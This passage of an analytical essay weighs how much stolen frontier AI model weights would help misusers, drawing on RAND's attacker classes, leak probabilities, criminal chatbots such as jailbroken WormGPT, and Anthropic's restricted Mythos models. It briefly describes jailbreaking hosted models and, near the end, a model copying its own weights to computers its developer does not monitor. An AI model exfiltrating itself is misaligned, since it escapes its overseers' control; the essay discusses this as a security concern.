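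According to the essay, biology may not provide such a warning. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that models could go from making attacks slightly more effective to making them vastly more effective without anyone attempting one in between. The author thinks it more likely that AI will also make attempts more frequent, which would give governments some warning. That is a guess, and being wrong would do much more harm than it would with hacking.

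Even in hacking, a few months may be too short for defenders to adapt. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic of open releases who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Developers of open-weight models may give defenders little extra time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, but the delay lasted only two weeks, while Z.ai tested and strengthened the model's safeguards.

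Safeguards on hosted models can slow defenders down too. When an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the attack with the open-weight GLM-5.2 because leading hosted models refused to process the malicious code, according to F5 Labs. Defenders benefit most from the delay if the companies with the best models give them access that the general public doesn't have.

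The value of the delay still depends on keeping the leading model's weights secure. A hospital that expects six months to prepare for a new level of hacking ability loses that time if a criminal group steals the model on the day it is finished. If the theft goes unnoticed, the hospital won't know it needs to hurry.

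## Which attackers and which models make the difference large?

States are the attackers best able to steal model weights from a leading AI company, but they already have their own hackers and laboratories. The people who would benefit most from a model without safeguards usually couldn't steal one. The harm from a theft therefore depends heavily on who the thief is and whether the stolen copy spreads to others. It also depends on the model, because a thief gains much more from one that nobody outside the company can use.

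### Who could steal a leading model

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), sorts attackers into five classes by skill, money and existing access. Roughly, these are amateurs, lone professionals, criminal syndicates and insiders, routine operations by the states best at hacking, and those states' top-priority operations. The researchers listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from cracking passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover, and asked experts how feasible each one was for each class.

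Eight of the 38 methods were likely to be feasible only for the two state classes. Criminals or insiders might use as many as 30 others, but this doesn't necessarily mean that attackers other than states can steal a model. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security, and a method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain. If a theft requires four such steps and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance at each, the theft succeeds only about 6 per cent of the time.

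RAND points out that many attempts can make a success likely even when each one will probably fail. If twenty groups each had an independent 6 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because a defence that stops one group will probably stop others like it.

Insiders are the main exception to the rule that only states can steal weights, because an employee who can already read the weights doesn't have to break in. The experts disagreed about many of the more exotic attacks but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Most people who work with a model only need to run it, so companies can reduce this risk with software that lets them do that without letting them copy the weights.

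It is hard to tell how often states succeed. RAND says most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but that is weak evidence that no state has a stolen model.

### Who would gain from having it

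The skills needed to steal a model differ from those needed to do harm with it. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that tests of AI misuse often don't specify the assumed attacker, and proposes six attributes for describing one: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. RAND's classes combine most of these into a single scale. That works for rating who could steal a model, but is less suited to rating who could do harm with it, because expert hackers may know nothing about virology and a trained virologist may not know how to break into a data centre.

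The strongest states have the least need for a model's advice. RAND cites remarks by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. A state with that many doesn't need a chatbot to explain how to break into a network, although it may want one to do the work faster, as the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. The weights would mainly give such a state secrecy and scale.

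A state with good hackers and weak science could gain more. North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million on cyber operations, according to figures RAND cites, so a country doesn't have to be rich to be good at cyber theft. Zhang quotes Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a programme might be able to steal a model and also need its help. But Opus 4.6 was a public model, so the programme could have tried to jailbreak it instead of stealing it.

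Small groups and individuals who want to cause mass casualties have the fewest alternatives. They may lack the expertise, colleagues and money of a state programme, and good advice could replace some of the expertise. But unless one of them works at a leading AI company, they depend on someone else to steal the weights and pass them on. Most also couldn't pay for the hardware to run the model.

### How a stolen copy could spread

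The expected extra harm from a theft can be written as

A + p × B

where A is the harm the thief does with the copy, p is the chance that the copy becomes public, and B is the harm everyone else then does with it. Suppose A is 1, B is 100 and p is 5 per cent. The total is 6, and 5 of that comes from a leak that probably won't happen. Someone who thinks states would gain little from a stolen model can therefore still worry about theft, if they think the copy might spread.

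The best-known precedent is the first LLaMA, which Meta shared with approved researchers in 2023 and which soon became available to everyone. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the best, and possibly a second. The other candidate is a model from Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024 and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, so neither contradicts the finding of no confirmed theft.

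With so many holders, a leak was almost inevitable. If each of 500 people has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a file, the chance that it leaks is more than 99 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for five people. If an intelligence agency steals a model, the risk of a leak is probably closer to that of the smaller group, because the agency has good reasons to keep the copy to itself.

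Banerjee gives two of these reasons. A state would harm its diplomatic relations by revealing that it had stolen an American company's best model, and AI companies would respond by tightening their security, which could make the next theft harder. A thief might instead sell the weights secretly to another government for $100 million or more, though Banerjee doubts they would be worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Activists who believe that all models should be free might publish a stolen copy, but Banerjee thinks they are very unlikely to get one unless hacking becomes far easier than defending against it.

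Even an intelligence agency that steals a model can have it stolen in turn. RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security include several US intelligence agencies. In 2017 WikiLeaks said it had obtained a large collection of the CIA's secret hacking tools.

Something close to an onward leak has already happened without anyone stealing the weights. RAND's 38 methods include distillation, which requires only access to a hosted model. US agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with data from Claude Fable 5, and by publishing Kimi K3, Moonshot apparently gave everyone part of Fable 5's ability. Unlike an intelligence agency, a company with the resources to copy a model may have commercial reasons to give the result away.

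A leaked leading model would reach fewer people today than LLaMA did. The smallest LLaMA had 7 billion parameters, and hobbyists were soon running it on laptops, whereas a model the size of K3 needs about 24 specialised chips. Most people who wanted to use such a model would have to rent hardware or find someone to run it for them.

The timing of a leak also affects B. If a stolen model becomes public six months after the theft, open-weight models may by then be able to do most of what it can, so B could be close to zero. A leak in the first week would be much worse.

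### What misusers choose now

Known misusers mostly use whatever is easiest to get. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two criminal chatbots sold under the name WormGPT. One was xAI's hosted Grok with added jailbreak instructions, and the other appeared to run on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The sellers had already dealt with the safeguards, so their customers only had to pay. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters stole API keys and used a hosted model at somebody else's expense. People who make sexual deepfakes download image models that others have already customised.

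Criminals' choice of models supports the sceptic on ordinary crime. Many could have downloaded an open-weight model and run it privately, but they often used a hosted one even though the provider could read their prompts. Convenience and quality evidently mattered more to them than secrecy. Even the state-sponsored group in the espionage campaign accepted the risk that the provider would see what it was doing.

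But none of these people are known to have had a stolen leading model to choose from, so their choices only show how they compare hosted models with open-weight ones, which are usually weaker. A criminal who prefers a jailbroken Claude to an unguarded DeepSeek might still prefer an unguarded Claude to both.

Hosted models are also overrepresented in known cases of misuse because providers can see how people use them. Suppose 100 criminal groups use hosted models and 100 others run downloaded ones. If providers catch 30 per cent of the groups using hosted models, and outside investigators find 3 per cent of the rest, the public will hear of 30 cases involving hosted models and 3 involving downloaded ones. Hosted models will seem ten times as popular with criminals, even though the same number of groups use each kind.

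Common crimes are a poor guide to rare ones. If one misuser in 10,000 wants to kill thousands of people, a random sample of 1,000 misusers has about a 90 per cent chance of including no such person (0.9999^1000). A fraudster whose account is closed loses a day's work and can open another. Someone planning a biological attack has much more to fear from a provider that reads the prompts and calls the police, so secrecy might matter far more to them. There are too few known cases to tell what such people would choose.

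### Four kinds of model

The value of stolen weights also depends on what the attacker can do without them, and that differs from model to model.

| Kind of model | Example from 2026 | Best alternative to stealing it | What the weights add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, weakly guarded | Grok 4.5 in July | A jailbreak, for a few hundred dollars in most domains | Little extra ability, but secrecy and permanence |
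| Public, strongly guarded | Claude Fable 5 in July | An expert's jailbreak, or a weaker model | A lot for long or dangerous work that only a leading model can do |
| Open-weight | Kimi K3 | Downloading it | Nothing |
| Unreleased | Claude Mythos Preview in April | A jailbreak of an older or rival model | The model's whole lead over that alternative, as well as freedom from safeguards |

The sceptical argument is strongest for weakly guarded public models. It also holds trivially for the theft of an open-weight model because, as RAND notes, there is no point in securing particular copies of weights that anyone can download. Whether the developer should have published the weights is a separate question, because the alternative to publishing is that nobody outside the company has them.

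For strongly guarded public models, how much the weights add depends on the attacker. A state can employ specialists as skilled as AISI's, so it may gain little extra ability from the weights. An ordinary criminal group without such specialists would gain more, but is less able to steal the weights. Theft gives less advantage to the attackers most capable of it because the same skills help them jailbreak the model.

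Jailbreaking skills don't give an attacker an alternative to stealing the weights of an unreleased model, because the attacker has no access to a hosted version. The premise that a determined person can jailbreak the hosted version is therefore false for such a model.

### The case of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said in the model's system card that it had decided against making the model generally available because of a large increase in capabilities. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. Anthropic offered access to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. About 150 organisations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly,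 while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

Those organisations paid to use the model but never received its weights, so they couldn't leak them as the researchers who had LLaMA could. A hacker could still have stolen login details from one of them, so an attacker may be able to use even a restricted model without stealing its weights. But Anthropic can cancel stolen login details as soon as it notices the theft, which it can't do with stolen weights.

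Anthropic held the model back because it didn't trust the available safeguards. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that general release would need safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking abilities, and that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no AI developer had yet built them. It adds that the safeguards would have to be precise, because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison, a software developer, quotes the company's plan to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. He thinks the extra time for trusted teams is a reasonable trade-off.

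On 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that the public Fable 5 was the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but with more safeguards. When a request to Fable 5 triggered these safeguards, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. An attacker who got past the safeguards could use the ability that Anthropic had restricted in Mythos 5.

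The release therefore restored the baseline for the sceptic's argument. Before 9 June, a thief with a Mythos-class model gained its entire lead over the public alternatives, but afterwards gained only what Fable 5's safeguards withheld. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

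The size of the lead is disputed. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports Senator Mark Warner's claim that Mythos needed hours rather than weeks to break into "almost all of our classified systems". Warner attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency, and the agency declined to comment. The article also describes a letter in which more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

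Both could be true, because a model that can break into badly defended systems may not be the only one that can. The letter's signatories wanted the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down what was special about those models. But many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work, so they had some basis for comparison. An unreleased model gives a thief a large advantage only if nothing comparable is available elsewhere, so if the signatories were right, a thief with Mythos would have had a smaller lead over someone with a jailbroken rival model than Anthropic's caution suggests.

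### What holding a model back does to the value of theft

Anthropic returned to this policy in the autumn. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". The company had found that these classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. It also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

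Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. This is true of a hosted model, but misuse of a stolen one depends much more on what the developer left out of the training data and who has the copy.

Holding a model back reduces the total risk but gives attackers more to gain from stealing its weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker would succeed 6 per cent of the time with a new model's weights, 4 per cent with a jailbroken public version of it, and 2 per cent with a jailbroken older model. Stealing the weights would then add 4 percentage points if the new model is held back, but only 2 if it is public.

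| Developer's decision | Chance of success without theft | Chance with stolen weights | What the theft adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the new model | 4% | 6% | 2 points |
| Hold it back | 2% | 6% | 4 points |

The delay halves the danger from everyone who can't steal the model, but doubles what a thief gains from stealing it. It doesn't change the 6 per cent, so the policy works only if the weights stay secure. A company that withholds a model because its filters are weak therefore has more reason to invest in security while it improves the filters.

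Anthropic seems to have recognised this. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Delaying training also avoids the problem in the table, because the new model's weights don't exist yet and so can't be stolen.

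Developers use and test every leading model internally before releasing it, even if they plan to publish it as soon as possible. A few weeks of early access may be of little use to a fraudster, but could help a state find flaws in other countries' networks before defenders have a comparable model.

### Reasons to guard weights that have nothing to do with misuse

A company would have a commercial reason to protect its weights even if jailbreaks worked perfectly, and that reason predates concerns about AI and biological weapons. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A competitor who stole the weights would have the model and pay only to run it.

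Stolen weights could also help rival governments. Banerjee gives the example of a company that secretly uses a model to make its AI research five times faster. A state that stole the model could speed up its own research too, and perhaps overtake the company's home country. This would matter a great deal even if nobody used the model for a crime. Amodei's essay says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and Lotz quotes Amodei's remark that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A theft could wipe out a lead that short.

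The national security argument has also always been partly about future models. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, RAND's Sella Nevo said the biggest concern was future models rather than those available at the time, and thought it plausible that models would have significant national security importance within two years. Good security takes years to build, so a company that waits until its models are dangerous will start too late.

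Guarding the weights protects only part of a company's lead. Banerjee thinks weights alone reveal little about how the developer trained the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats training methods as a separate security problem and identifies 44 ways to steal them. An employee can reveal some of these methods in a short conversation, but can't hand over a file of several terabytes that way.

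Banerjee also lists the model itself as a potential thief, since it might copy its own weights to computers that its developer doesn't monitor. Jailbreaks are irrelevant here, because the concern is that the model would act without human control. But many measures that stop a human from copying the weights would also make this harder.

Someone can therefore accept the sceptical argument about misuse and still support strong security for weights. A company's large security budget is poor evidence that stolen weights would greatly help criminals or terrorists, because the company may mainly want to protect its lead over competitors and rival states. The commercial motive for protecting weights disappears when a developer chooses to publish them, so the case against publication depends more on misuse and on what rival states would gain.
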